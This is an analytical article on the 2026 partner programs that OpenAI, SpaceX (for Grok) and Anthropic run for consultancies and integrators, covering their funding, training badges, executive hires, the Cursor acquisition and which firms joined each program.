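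In the insurer's case, OpenAI might cover a tenth of the $700,000 integration bill. The insurer spends $300,000 a year on usage, so OpenAI would recover its $70,000 in just under three months, before computing costs. Without that money, the project might stay a trial, and the insurer might not renew its licences. These figures are hypothetical, and OpenAI has not published what share of a project it will pay or whether the saving goes to the customer or the integrator.

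OpenAI won't divide the $150 million evenly among the 2,500 partners it had by November, but the average would be $60,000 each, less than a tenth of that one integration bill. This suggests that the money can sway a customer's decision or pay for a course, but that most firms will have to build their OpenAI business at their own expense.

Kapase confirmed in November that more money would follow in 2027, but she gave no amount. There is no public breakdown of the spending so far.

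### Eliza and the first four months

About 2,500 firms had joined by 18 November, or roughly 20 a day since the network opened. OpenAI reviews applications, so the figure probably counts only accepted firms, though the company has not defined it. Kapase never set a target for partners, so it is unclear whether 2,500 is more or fewer than OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI hasn't published a figure for how many systems these firms have put into daily use, which is a more important question. The program page lists some customers' results, including an 80 percent cut in handling time for a service-centre assistant at the retailer Target and a 16 percent rise in the value of bookings at Norwegian Cruise Line. OpenAI attributes these results to customers' work with OpenAI and its partners collectively, but doesn't say which partner was involved in each case or how the customer measured the change.

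Eliza has given more detail than most partners. Garden told Haranas that the firm had signed about 50 clients in 2026, was pursuing another 100 with OpenAI, and had earned about 500 badges. It has also set up more than 20,000 users on ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, and the agent systems it has built for customers support more than 140,000 employees. Engineers build these systems and work alongside what Garden calls AI deployment managers, whom he considers the unsung heroes of the business.

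These are good numbers for a young firm, but the program can't account for all of them. The 50 clients cover the whole year, and the program opened halfway through it. The other 100 are prospects. Garden also has an unusually close relationship with OpenAI. Eliza builds only on OpenAI's technology, and he believes it may be the only partner in the world to have publicly committed to that. Ignacio Guillen, who became one of OpenAI's partner directors in October, had just spent a short time at Eliza.

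Garden bases the commitment on his experience in the cloud business. He was part of the team that co-founded Caylent, which built its business around AWS and is now a large Anthropic partner. He later helped build phData around Snowflake, the data company, and 66degrees around Google. He told Haranas that small firms that tried to serve both AWS and Microsoft struggled to keep up two sets of skills and two vendor relationships. He expects the same to happen with AI models, and compares the choice to one between Coke and Pepsi.

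Other partners disagree. Shub Bhowmick, who runs the engineering firm Tredence, said developers want to combine models and send each task to whichever suits it (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'*). Justin Copie, chief executive of the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told CRN much the same. His firm is committed to one cloud provider but chooses a model for each job.

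Who is right depends on how hard it will be to switch models. Garden concedes that switching is relatively easy today but expects it to get harder as the products adapt to large companies. If he is right, Eliza will have a head start with OpenAI's customers. If switching stays easy, Eliza will have turned away every customer that wanted a second model, in return for early access to new releases and a lot of attention from OpenAI's sales team.

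### From 300,000 people to 300,000 badges

OpenAI's most prominent target changed its unit during the year:

- 14 June: OpenAI aims to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. Kapase tells CRN that the company wants to certify 300,000 "individuals".
- 5 August: Jason Adae, a new partnerships director, speaks of training 300,000 professionals and getting them certified, in an interview with Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s New AWS Director On ‘Significant’ Codex, ChatGPT And Bedrock Opportunity*.
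- 22 October: the goal is still 300,000 certified consultants in Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Former AWS Partner Sales Leader To Drive AI Channel Growth*.
- 18 November: Haranas describes the goal as 300,000 badges, and Kapase says OpenAI will pass it that month.

OpenAI offers about 15 badges, each covering one subject, such as agent building, cybersecurity or ChatGPT. Some are for salespeople and others are for technical staff. A consultant who earns three badges still counts as one trained person, so the number of badges earned can exceed the number of people trained.

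If badge holders average three badges each, 300,000 badges represent 100,000 people, a third of the June target. The true number could be anywhere from 20,000, if everyone has all 15, to 300,000, if everyone has just one. Even in the last case, OpenAI would have certified 300,000 people only if it counts someone with a single badge as a certified consultant. It has not said whether it does.

Anthropic reported that about 75,000 people held about 85,000 of its certifications at the end of August. The same ratio would give OpenAI around 265,000 people. The real number is probably lower, because Anthropic had only four exams at the time and OpenAI divides its training into many more pieces. Eliza's 500 badges, for instance, could belong to as few as 34 people.

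It is also unclear who changed the unit. In her November quote, Kapase gives the number 300,000 but does not say "badges", a word that comes from Haranas's account of the goal. Haranas also dated the goal to the start of 2026, months before Kapase joined or the program existed. Kapase may have redefined the target, or Haranas may have merged two figures that happened to be close. OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the difference.

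Haranas compared badges to partner specializations, while Garden called them OpenAI's equivalent of certifications. Garden's comparison is more accurate, since people earn badges and firms earn specializations. Philip Larson, who runs the program under Kapase, lists badges and specializations separately among his responsibilities.

Badges may also go out of date quickly. Kapase told CRN in June that OpenAI was releasing a major new GPT version every six weeks. At that pace, a badge earned at the July opening would have been three releases old by mid-November. Short courses suit this schedule because OpenAI can rewrite one without changing the others. OpenAI has published no rule on when a badge expires, while Anthropic stops counting a certified person after 90 days without using Claude.

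Even 100,000 people in four months would be a lot to train. Partners needed the training, since fewer than one in five channel firms felt ready to succeed in AI, according to an Omdia survey that Channel Dive cited in June. OpenAI also has until the end of December to reach the original target, and could show its progress by publishing the number of people who hold at least one badge.

### Who OpenAI hired

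Between April and October, OpenAI filled its senior partner posts and top sales job with people from the cloud industry. CRN's *Google Cloud’s 6 Key Execs Who Left For Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft* gives Kapase's former title, and *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026) describes the other five executives' moves.

| Person | Former post | Post at OpenAI | Hired in 2026 |
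|---|---|---|---|
| Colleen Kapase | Vice president of channels and global head of partner programs, Google Cloud | Vice president of strategic global partnerships and ecosystems | April |
| Philip Larson | Managing director, Google Cloud Partner Network | Senior director, OpenAI Partner Network | July |
| Jason Adae | Head of partner sales for the UK and Ireland, AWS | Director of partnerships for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | July |
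| Dali Rajic | President and chief operating officer, Wiz | Chief revenue officer | August |
| Brian Kane | Head of global partner development, Google Cloud | Director of cloud partnerships | September |
| Ignacio Guillen | Senior leader of partner sales for commercial accounts, AWS | Go-to-market partner director | October |

Kapase left Google Cloud suddenly in March. Google had a replacement ready, former Microsoft head of worldwide channel sales David Smith, according to CRN's *Google Cloud Partner Program Chief Departs*. Kapase joined OpenAI a month later. Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, announced the appointment together with Codex Labs, which sends OpenAI's experts to help customers adopt Codex, according to CRN's *Channel Superstar Colleen Kapase Joins OpenAI To Lead ‘Epic’ Go-To-Market Model*. Dresser also named seven consulting firms that would help spread Codex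 worldwide. OpenAI was already working with big consultancies on that one product when Kapase began building a partner program for all its products.

Larson's career closely resembles hers. Both worked on partner programs at VMware, which makes software for running data centres, then at Snowflake, then at Google Cloud, where they helped create the program that went live in January 2026. Six months later they launched OpenAI's partner program.

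Larson's role in designing the program is uncertain. He announced on LinkedIn on 13 July that he had joined, two days before the program opened and a month after OpenAI announced the tiers. His responsibilities include the program's structure, funding, training and badges, so he can change the design even if he didn't create it.

Kane and Adae manage relations with the cloud providers, through which many customers buy OpenAI's models. Kane now leads the team that works with Google Cloud, his former employer. *OpenAI Hires Another Google Cloud Global Partner Executive* (Haranas, 2026) reported that he previously ran partnerships with software vendors at AWS, where he set up a centre for co-selling. Adae's first job at OpenAI was to build sales with AWS, which he had just left after eight years. By November his title covered partnerships across the whole region. Guillen had also spent more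 than eight years at AWS, selling through partners to startups, small businesses and large companies.

### What they brought from earlier programs

The OpenAI Partner Network's most obvious resemblance to Larson's earlier programs is its name. He worked on the VMware Partner Network, then managed the Snowflake Partner Network and the Google Cloud Partner Network before taking over OpenAI's.

OpenAI's program also resembles Google's in content. In January, Larson told CRN that Google's new program covered recruitment, training, joint business planning, marketing, co-selling, delivery and support, with a portal for partners. OpenAI's program has a portal and most of the same activities. Larson also said that AI was revolutionising every part of Google's program, and in April Kapase promised to use AI to train and support OpenAI's partners.

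Anthropic's program is also called a partner network and also has tiers, training, co-selling and a portal, but people from Salesforce, Asana and Databricks built it. The similarities are mostly to be expected when software companies hire experienced channel managers.

Kapase ran deal registration at both VMware and Citrix, according to the Channel Partners Conference, but OpenAI doesn't mention deal registration in its announcement or on its program page. OpenAI may well offer it inside the portal, and an integrator would want to know whether it does before giving OpenAI the insurer's name.

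Kapase told CRN that specializations had taken a long time to produce in her earlier jobs, but OpenAI had them ready at the start. She announced the program less than two months after joining the company.

### Rajic's wider job

Dali Rajic, whose job includes partners, runs all of OpenAI's revenue organisation, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 13 August. *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the commercial staff numbered about 1,200 under Dresser. Rajic is known for leading sales at AppDynamics, which monitors software performance, and then at the security companies Zscaler and Wiz. CRN counts him among the hires from Google, but he joined Wiz in 2024 and Google bought it only in 2026.

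Partners still depend on Rajic, because co-selling needs salespeople who are willing to share a customer. His former colleagues told Forlini that he treats sales as a science. He tracks early signs of success, such as how many first meetings and product demonstrations a new salesperson has arranged, and quickly removes people who fall short. A salesperson under that pressure might welcome an integrator that can arrange a meeting with the insurer's chief executive, but might avoid the integrator if it would get the credit for the meeting. OpenAI has not published how it shares credit with partners.

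His background in security fits OpenAI's plan to sell more cybersecurity services, which the company has made a specialization for partners. Kapase told Haranas that Rajic understood security and was "incredibly partner-oriented", but she works in the sales organisation he leads and was unlikely to criticise him.

Rajic took over the department amid several executive departures. Dresser left after less than a year. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had left earlier in the summer to look after her health, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, took over the revenue organisation in early July. The head of sales for the Americas was leaving after five months. OpenAI told Forlini that other fast-growing companies have similar turnover. But each departure can mean that a partner has to explain its business to a new person, and one of Forlini's sources wondered whether Rajic would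 still be there in 12 to 18 months.

### How partners see the hires

Partners who had worked with Kapase and Larson at Google were sorry to lose them. In CRN's *Google Partners ‘Saddened’ And ‘Shocked’ By Sudden Exit Of Channel Leader*, one chief executive recalled that Kapase used to phone him herself with bad news. Jhon Alexander of Quantiphi, an AI consultancy that had worked with her at Google Cloud and Snowflake, called her a strong advocate for partners and expected her to open OpenAI to many more of them.

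The unnamed Google partner who was looking into OpenAI's requirements in July took Larson's arrival and the new program as a sign that OpenAI now understood it needed the channel to grow. Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of the solution provider BizCloud Experts, said OpenAI and its rivals were spending freely on proven people, and he expected their channels to keep growing.

Analysts had reached similar views in June based on the program alone. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Channel Dive that OpenAI was turning from consumers toward large organisations and wanted revenue soon. Alex Smith of Futurum thought OpenAI needed a stronger set of partners to beat Anthropic outright, because Anthropic was quickly catching up among business customers.

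These inferences are reasonable, but the hires show only that OpenAI was willing to pay for people who had run large partner programs and knew the cloud providers from the inside. They don't show whether those people will repeat their earlier success at a company whose products change every six weeks. Most of the praise also comes from firms that hope to do business with OpenAI and have good reason to be polite about its managers.

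Copie told Haranas in October that executives with AWS and Google experience could get started quickly, and that his firm, Innovative Solutions, would build its OpenAI partnership "with confidence". But he also said the partnership was all about being able to use OpenAI's models through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The firm was preparing to move customers' OpenAI work from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's. In July, before Kane or Guillen arrived, Copie had told CRN that he was looking at OpenAI because of what it was doing with AWS.

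## SpaceX's Super Intelligence Partner Network for Grok

SpaceX got much of its channel by buying Cursor, the coding startup, in August 2026, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI hired experienced channel managers one at a time. Ten weeks later, on 22 October, SpaceX announced its own partner program, the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network. The program is for companies that build products and services with Grok, which apply through SpaceX's website.

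SpaceX has said less about its program than Anthropic or OpenAI has about theirs. Much of the public information on how it works comes from one partner, the solution provider Ahead.

### Two kinds of partner

SpaceXSI sorts partners by the work they do. Transformation Partners, which include integrators, consultancies and services firms, deploy Grok across a customer's organisation. Marketplace Partners build plug-ins and integrations that connect Grok to tools the customer already has. If the insurer in the earlier example chose Grok, the integrator working on its claims database would be a Transformation Partner, and the maker of its document-storage software would be a Marketplace Partner. SpaceX offers training, tools and support to both.

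Kovar reported that each kind of partner has three tiers. A Transformation Partner's tier depends on its experience and its customers' success. Scott Blahauvietz, who leads AI sales at Ahead, described the criteria to Kovar as "capability, engineers, and some customer metrics". He thought the program was much like those of other frontier developers.

SpaceX has tiers for software vendors, while Anthropic ranked only service firms in its June announcement. A vendor's rank could help the insurer if it reflected how many customers use a plug-in, or how quickly the vendor repairs it when Grok changes. SpaceX didn't explain in its announcement what a vendor has to do to move up.

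### Accrediting engineers

SpaceX trains partners' staff through its Forward Deployed Engineer accreditation program. Kovar wrote that Transformation Partners deliver their services through these engineers. The accreditation therefore seems basic to a Transformation Partner's work, whereas OpenAI describes its equivalent as the highest level of partner training.

By the launch, SpaceX had trained engineers at more than 30 organisations, but it did not say how many engineers. Its count of organisations therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's count of certified people or OpenAI's count of badges.

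Fewer than a quarter of the 130-odd early-access companies may therefore have had an accredited engineer. That share probably understates progress among service firms, because companies that write plug-ins have little need for engineers at customers' offices. SpaceX has not said how many of the 130 were Transformation Partners, but if half were, nearly half of those would have had an accredited engineer.

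### What SpaceX left out

SpaceX's announcement doesn't list partner tiers or the requirements for reaching them. It doesn't mention a fund either, though Anthropic and OpenAI both announced one at the start. It also omits deal registration, referral payments and how often SpaceX reviews a partner's rank. CRN asked SpaceX to discuss the details, but SpaceX did not respond.

Partners may learn more once they apply, and Ahead evidently knows what SpaceX will measure. But, as with OpenAI's program, the hypothetical consultancy has to decide how much to invest before it knows what it would get. Applying might take an afternoon. Training five engineers for two weeks would cost $100,000 in lost fees if each normally bills $2,000 a day.

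Customers may also have trouble checking whether a firm is a partner. On the day of the launch, the company zeb announced that it was a "Launch Partner" and would use its own deployment software, Substrate, to bring SpaceX's AI into businesses. The company named no customers and gave no results. EconoTimes' *zeb Says It Joined SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) compared the announcement with SpaceX's launch page, which profiled four partners and didn't list zeb. SpaceX never said the page was complete, so zeb may well be a partner.

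SpaceX has some experience building a business sales operation. In May it disclosed that it had assembled sales and engineering teams for Starlink, its satellite internet service, to serve aircraft, ships and vehicles. Kovar counts the Grok program as the company's second move into the channel. But connecting a ship to the internet is very different from changing how a claims department works, so the experience that came from Cursor matters more for Grok.

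### What came with Cursor

SpaceX first agreed to help Cursor train coding models. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reported in April that SpaceX could either buy the startup for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration alone. In June, four days after going public, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). SpaceX's accounts list a purchase price of $42.5 billion and another $23.4 billion in share awards tied to employees' future service. More than a third of the combined amount depends on Cursor's employees staying. This is good for partners, who would otherwise risk losing their contacts there.

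Cursor also brought roughly 50,000 business customers. *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX's Grok And Cursor?*, by the research firm Forrester, describes these customers as the biggest gain from the purchase, because developers were already using Cursor inside companies that SpaceX's salespeople could not have approached cold.

Ahead joined SpaceX's program through Cursor, which it had partnered with before the purchase. Blahauvietz told Kovar he didn't think SpaceX's AI business had "a very mature partner program" of its own, and he credited Cursor with much of what the business has done since. He knew Cursor first, so he may give it more credit than a newcomer would.

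The little known about the program's management supports him. Kovar concluded from a LinkedIn profile that Ashley Hickey appears to be in charge. She is SpaceX's director of North America channels and held the same title at Cursor, after channel jobs at the security companies Cyera and Rubrik. Her title covers only North America, but SpaceX says its partners work around the world. Either a more senior executive runs the whole program, or SpaceX has so far given it lower priority than OpenAI gave its own, which a vice president leads.

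Cursor's influence also shows in the work partners do first. In SpaceX's announcement, the consultancy Bain talked mainly about software development, where it saw a shift from people writing code with AI's help to AI doing most of the work. Blahauvietz talked about Ahead's program for using AI throughout software development, from planning to testing and maintenance.

The insurer could start such a project with its existing software, well before using a model to read claims. Suppose its claims database is twenty years old and the people who wrote it have retired. The integrator's engineers could use the coding tool to work out what each part does, write tests that record its current behavior, and replace the parts one by one. Coding is a sensible first use because engineers can test the result before anyone relies on it.

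But SpaceX promises to deploy Grok across whole organisations, and most of an insurer's employees don't write code. Blahauvietz expects SpaceX to integrate Cursor and Grok more closely and then to start "finding those enterprise use cases", which suggests partners are still looking for them.

### From Cursor to Grok Build

SpaceX retired the Cursor name on 30 November. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that the product kept the agent harness that had made it popular. A harness is the software around a model that lets it open files, run commands and check the results. Grok Build, SpaceX's existing terminal-based coding tool, now runs on Cursor's agent framework as a companion to the desktop app, so SpaceX has in effect rebranded Cursor's technology.

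The practical changes for partners are small:

- From 7 December, teams that call the tool from Slack, GitHub, Linear or Jira have to type @Build instead of @Cursor.
- Existing command-line and API scripts keep working.
- SpaceX announced no changes to prices or plans.
- SpaceX says it rewrote the tool and made it three to ten times faster. The new window for managing agents is still in open beta.

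An integrator has to revise its proposals and training material, and tell customers' developers about the new command. Its claims about the product's independence are harder to revise. Ehsan wrote that developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used, but the tool now carries the name of one model. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who became a senior vice president at SpaceXSI, said the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice, and customers can still use models from Anthropic and Google.

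SpaceX can't keep that promise alone, because other companies own the models. In August OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models. It reportedly set the cutoff for 12 November, then postponed it indefinitely. Firms joining the partner program at its launch on 22 October were therefore doing so three weeks before Cursor, its main product, might lose one of its most popular model suppliers. A cutoff would have meant that a customer using OpenAI's models in Cursor had to change either the model or the tool, and that its integrator had to test everything again.

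Constantin (2026) reported on 3 December, in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, that OpenAI had changed its mind and agreed to keep its models in Grok Build. The agreement removes the immediate danger, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell coding tools that compete with Grok Build, so each still has a reason to withhold its best models. An integrator that sets up Grok Build for a customer would be wise to test the work on at least two companies' models.

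SpaceX's tool lets customers choose their model. A partner in the Grok program can therefore install the tool and train a customer's programmers on it, and those programmers may still use Claude. SpaceX didn't say in its announcement whether such a customer counts toward the partner's tier. If only Grok usage counts, partners such as Ahead will have a reason to recommend Grok even when another model would do the job better.

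### Late to business customers

xAI brought out its Grok Business and Grok Enterprise subscriptions only around the start of 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought it. Channel Insider's *Grok Goes Enterprise as xAI Targets Business Use* (2026) described added security, privacy and administrative controls, and a market already crowded with similar products.

Over the next few months, Elon Musk complained that xAI's coding tools couldn't keep up with Claude Code or Codex and said the company "was not built right first time around", according to the newsletter The Signal. Executives from SpaceX and Tesla came in to assess the remaining staff and dismissed those they considered inadequate. All 11 of Musk's co-founders left. Several countries opened formal investigations into Grok over sexualised images of people, including children, and the company faced lawsuits in the United States.

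The products improved quickly after that. In July, SpaceX and Cursor introduced Grok 4.5, a model for coding, agents and office work, a week after SpaceX released a tool for building customer-service phone agents. The Information said SpaceX was "late to the party" with both, but saw them as evidence that the company was still trying to build a regular AI business. In August, The Signal reported that the next model, Grok 4.6, had scored 61 on the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At that point, partners could no longer dismiss Grok as a weak model.

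Grok Bot, which SpaceX launched on 11 August, is its main product for employees who don't write code. Zhitong Finance's *SpaceXAI launches “all-weather digital colleague” Grok Bot* described an agent that works around the clock and logs in to a company's tools as a colleague would. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors on 20 October that Grok Bot had more than 800,000 weekly paying users, twice as many as a month earlier, and that companies were using it more and more in sales, marketing, IT and engineering. Bloomberg reported her remarks, and 凤凰网's *SpaceX联手英伟达等130多家公司，部署并改进Grok AI系统* (2026) relayed them in Chinese.

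That is fast growth for a product ten weeks old. However, the number comes from SpaceX and is a count of users, not organisations, so a freelancer with a paid subscription and a bank employee whose firm pays for one each add one to the total. An integrator estimating demand would want to know how many companies have bought Grok Bot for a whole department, because those are the customers that pay for integration.

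Some of the early business customers had other ties to Musk. The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reports in *SpaceX联合英伟达等，打造AI合作网络* (2026) that SpaceX has used relationships with companies in his business circle to find customers. Its example is the investment firm Apollo, which helped finance SpaceX's AI business and was one of the first on Wall Street to test Grok internally. A lender has reasons to try its borrower's product that the insurer doesn't have, so partners will get a better idea of demand from customers without such ties.

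### Income from renting out computers

SpaceX's AI business made a profit in the third quarter of 2026, which surprised Wall Street. The profit came mainly from renting out computing capacity at its Memphis data centres. The tenants include Anthropic and Google, which both sell models that compete with Grok.

The AI business took in $7.56 billion that quarter, compared with $5.25 billion for the division that includes Starlink, EconoTimes reported. Cursor contributed $608 million in the seven weeks after the purchase closed, about 8 percent of the AI total. At that rate, Cursor would bring in roughly $4.6 billion a year, so partners are dealing with a substantial software business, even though most of the AI revenue comes from elsewhere.

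Reflection AI, a startup that develops open-source models, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 to rent chips in the Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That is $450 million a quarter, about three-quarters of what Cursor earned in its first seven weeks under SpaceX.

The payments would total $6.3 billion, but *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Only about the first six months of payments, or $900 million, were certain when the two companies signed. If other leases have similar terms, SpaceX could lose much of this income within a few months, or take the chips back for Grok.

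Musk was reluctant to enter this business at first, but it quickly became one of SpaceX's most lucrative, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. Over the summer, SpaceX discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft.

The rent gives SpaceX money to improve Grok and support partners while sales are still small, but it also means SpaceX can do well even if Grok doesn't. If the insurer chooses Claude, some of the computing power Anthropic needs to serve it may come from SpaceX's building in Memphis. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers using their models, so they need to look after the firms that bring those customers in. SpaceX could cut back its partner program with much less damage to its income.

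### Will companies buy Grok?

Forrester had serious doubts and advised technology executives to watch SpaceX "as a signal, not a supplier". It seems to have written its analysis in the summer, after SpaceX moved to buy Cursor but before the partner program existed.

Part of Forrester's objection was that SpaceX had no way to sell to large companies. It had sold rockets to a handful of government buyers, but selling software to thousands of businesses takes account teams, engineers and partners. Forrester thought the realistic course was to borrow a sales force from systems integrators and established software vendors. SpaceX's program does almost exactly that, so this objection is weaker now than in the summer.

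The program does less to address Forrester's technical objection. A company that wants agents throughout its operations needs tools to build them and a runtime, the software that keeps them working at scale. If the insurer's agents handle 4,000 claims a day, the runtime has to assign the work, limit which files each agent opens, record what it did and alert a person when it gets stuck. Forrester thought Cursor supplied some of the building tools and a way to run coding agents, but not a runtime for a whole business. Partners can add the missing software from other suppliers, as Ahead does by bringing in a large cloud provider. The insurer then gets a working system, but the cloud provider supplies much of it and may have its own models to sell.

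Forrester also doubted SpaceX's commitment. Large companies sign contracts for several years and want suppliers to stay interested throughout. Forrester thought this would be hard to promise for a founder who would rather colonise Mars than spend a decade serving corporate IT departments. Forrester acknowledged that paying $60 billion for Cursor is good evidence that SpaceX is serious about business software. The partner program adds a little more evidence, but neither guarantees that Grok will have the same managers or the same priority in 2029.

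Kelly Yeh of Phalanx Technology Group, a Virginia firm, is more optimistic. He told Kovar that some customers don't want to do business with Anthropic, Microsoft or Google, and that ChatGPT is already saturated, so a new program could fill a void. His firm hadn't yet contacted SpaceX but intended to. One reason he gave was that Musk wins more often than he loses.

Yeh's point about customers is stronger than his point about Musk. Blahauvietz also sees nearly every large company evaluating several suppliers. Some have chosen one or two, while others keep switching because they expect each new model to outperform the last. SpaceX can win business from such customers without having the best model all year.

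Another supplier may also help customers negotiate lower prices. Suppose moving the insurer's claims system to Grok would cost $100,000. If SpaceX offered a 10 percent discount on the insurer's $300,000 of yearly usage, the insurer would need more than three years to recover that cost, so it probably wouldn't move. But it could show the offer to its current supplier and ask for the same discount. If the supplier agreed, the insurer would save $30,000 a year without any engineering work.

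One advantage SpaceX has in competing on price is that it owns its data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI lease much of their capacity at rates that include the owner's profit. However, SpaceX can't rent a chip to Anthropic at the market rate while using it to run Grok. As long as tenants are waiting for capacity, the lost rent makes running Grok nearly as expensive for SpaceX as it would be for a competitor that leases its chips.

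The main worry about adopting Grok is that proprietary data could leak, a concern Yeh hears from all his clients. They worry about this with AI in general, so it isn't evidence that Grok is less safe than Claude or ChatGPT. But Grok Bot logs in to a company's own tools, so a mistake in its permissions could expose far more than one document. Buyers who remember the image scandal may also want more proof from SpaceX than from its competitors.

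Yeh's firm has built data lakes, which are large stores of a company's raw data, for a couple of clients. He is ready to connect one to Grok and see what Grok can do. A careful trial would start with a copy of the data lake containing invented customer records. His engineers could then ask Grok for records it shouldn't be able to open and check the logs to see what left the client's systems.

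## Which firms joined, and which joined more than one program

The consultancy Bain & Company belongs to all three programs. Accenture and PwC work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and EPAM Systems, a software engineering firm, is a partner of Anthropic and SpaceX. There are probably more overlaps, because most of the about 46,000 firms that have registered with Anthropic and the 2,500 that have joined OpenAI's program have never appeared in an announcement. An empty cell in this table therefore doesn't mean that a firm didn't join.

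The word in brackets shows who confirmed the firm's tier, or its partnership if no tier is given. "Developer" means Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, "firm" means only the firm itself, and "press" means a news report.

| Kind | Firm | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy consultancies | Bain & Company | Global Premier (developer) | Partner (developer) | Launch partner (developer) |
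| | McKinsey, BCG | | Partner (developer) | |
| Integrators and other large service firms | Accenture | Highest tier (press) | Partner (developer) | |
| | PwC | Highest tier (press) | Partner (firm) | |
| | Deloitte | Highest tier (press) | | |
| | Cognizant | Alliance (developer) | | |
| | Infosys | Alliance (press) | | |
| | KPMG | Staff rollout (developer) | | |
| | EPAM Systems | Partner (firm) | | Partner (press) |
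| | NTT Data, Tech Mahindra, Booz Allen Hamilton | | | Partner (press) |
| | Leidos, Slalom | Partner (developer) | | |
| | Insight Enterprises | | Advanced (firm) | |
| AI and engineering specialists | Caylent, deepsense.ai, Quantium, Tribe AI, Turing | Partner (developer) | | |
| | Entelect | Preferred (firm) | | |
| | Gorilla Logic, Making Sense | Select (press) | | |
| | Andela, CloudKeeper | Select (firm) | | |
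| | Eliza | | Advanced (press) | |
| | Tredence, Enlighten Designs | | Select (press) | |
| | Brillio, Straive | | Select (firm) | |
| | Ahead | | | Partner (firm) |
| | Galatiq | | | Partner (press) |
| | zeb | | | Launch partner (firm) |
| Software and data vendors | Databricks, Snowflake | | | Launch partner (developer) |
| Others | Nvidia | | | Launch partner (developer) |
| | Apollo | | | Partner (press) |

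Many smaller firms' ranks are public because the firms advertised them. Brillio (2026) announced its OpenAI Select rank in July, and Straive (2026) did the same in October through sponsored content in an Indian newspaper. PTI's *Tredence Becomes OpenAI Select Partner* (2026) appeared two weeks after the program opened. The technology company Insight Enterprises calls itself an Advanced partner and plans an OpenAI centre for midsize customers, according to EconoTimes' *Insight Joins OpenAI Partner Network, Plans OpenAI Center of Excellence* (2026).

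Most of these announcements are probably accurate, because a vendor could quickly deny a rank that a firm had invented. The announcement from Entelect (2026), a Johannesburg software firm, included a welcome from Anthropic's regional head. Sugue noted that buyers can look up Making Sense in Anthropic's public directory. zeb's claim to be a SpaceX launch partner has less support, because EconoTimes reported that the four partners on SpaceX's launch page were Bain, Databricks, Nvidia and Snowflake.

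The evidence for the big consultancies is uneven too. In June, CRN placed Deloitte, Accenture and PwC in Anthropic's highest tier, but called it by a name Anthropic doesn't use. Anthropic's *Service partners*, an early, unranked directory of eight firms, listed Deloitte. Cognizant, Infosys and KPMG are in the table because they have alliances with Anthropic or use Claude widely, which doesn't by itself give them a rank.

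### What data companies, a chip maker and an investor do there

Snowflake and Databricks store and analyse other companies' data. If the insurer keeps ten years of claims in Snowflake, a plug-in can let the model search them there, without copying them to another system. Snowflake charges customers for the computing they use, so it earns more when a model runs more searches, whoever made it. A data company therefore has little reason to favour one developer. Karl Kadon, who runs partner experience at Anthropic, told CRN he was excited about partners combining Claude with Snowflake and Databricks, particularly for security and governance.

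Nvidia makes the chips that many AI models run on and software that helps models run efficiently. Its engineers could help SpaceX make Grok faster or cheaper to run. Nvidia could also connect its own software to Grok, as a Marketplace Partner would, or have its programmers use Grok Build. 凤凰网, relaying Bloomberg's report, described the program as a way to deploy and improve Grok, and a chip maker is better placed to help improve it than to deploy it. Nvidia also gains whenever more people use AI, because that increases demand for chips.

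Apollo, the investment firm, is unlikely to install Grok for other companies, but it tried Grok early on its own work and can recommend it to the companies it owns. If an investment firm owned an insurer, for example, it could call the chief executive to suggest a trial, and a good result could lead to trials at twenty other companies in its portfolio. SpaceX would reach all of them through its relationship with the investment firm. But a chief executive may find it hard to refuse an owner's suggestion, so these sales are weaker evidence of Grok's quality than sales won against competitors.

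Galatiq is a more typical member. It sends engineers to work at customers' offices and help them deploy Grok.

### Bain in all three programs

Bain & Company, a consulting firm separate from the investor Bain Capital, joined Anthropic's program at the top tier, Global Premier, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (25 August 2026). The tier requires 1,000 certified people, which is about 5 percent of Bain's 19,000 employees. Anthropic didn't publish Bain's own figures for the tier's requirements.

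Bain has more than 1,500 specialists in AI, data and engineering, so it could fill the quota with two-thirds of them. It could also certify strategy consultants through the exam on everyday use of Claude. The announcement came between Anthropic's July and October promotion rounds. Bain may have qualified in July and waited to announce it, or Anthropic may have admitted it directly at that tier, which the partner agreement allows.

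All 19,000 employees have access to Claude, including its coding tool and its versions for Excel and Microsoft 365. More than 7,000 were using it within a few weeks, but Anthropic's announcement is inconsistent about when those weeks began. In the main text, the figure is from the pilot phase, while Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, is quoted as counting from the firm-wide deployment. The figure is a little over a third of the staff if Corfield is right, but otherwise the share depends on how many people were in the pilot.

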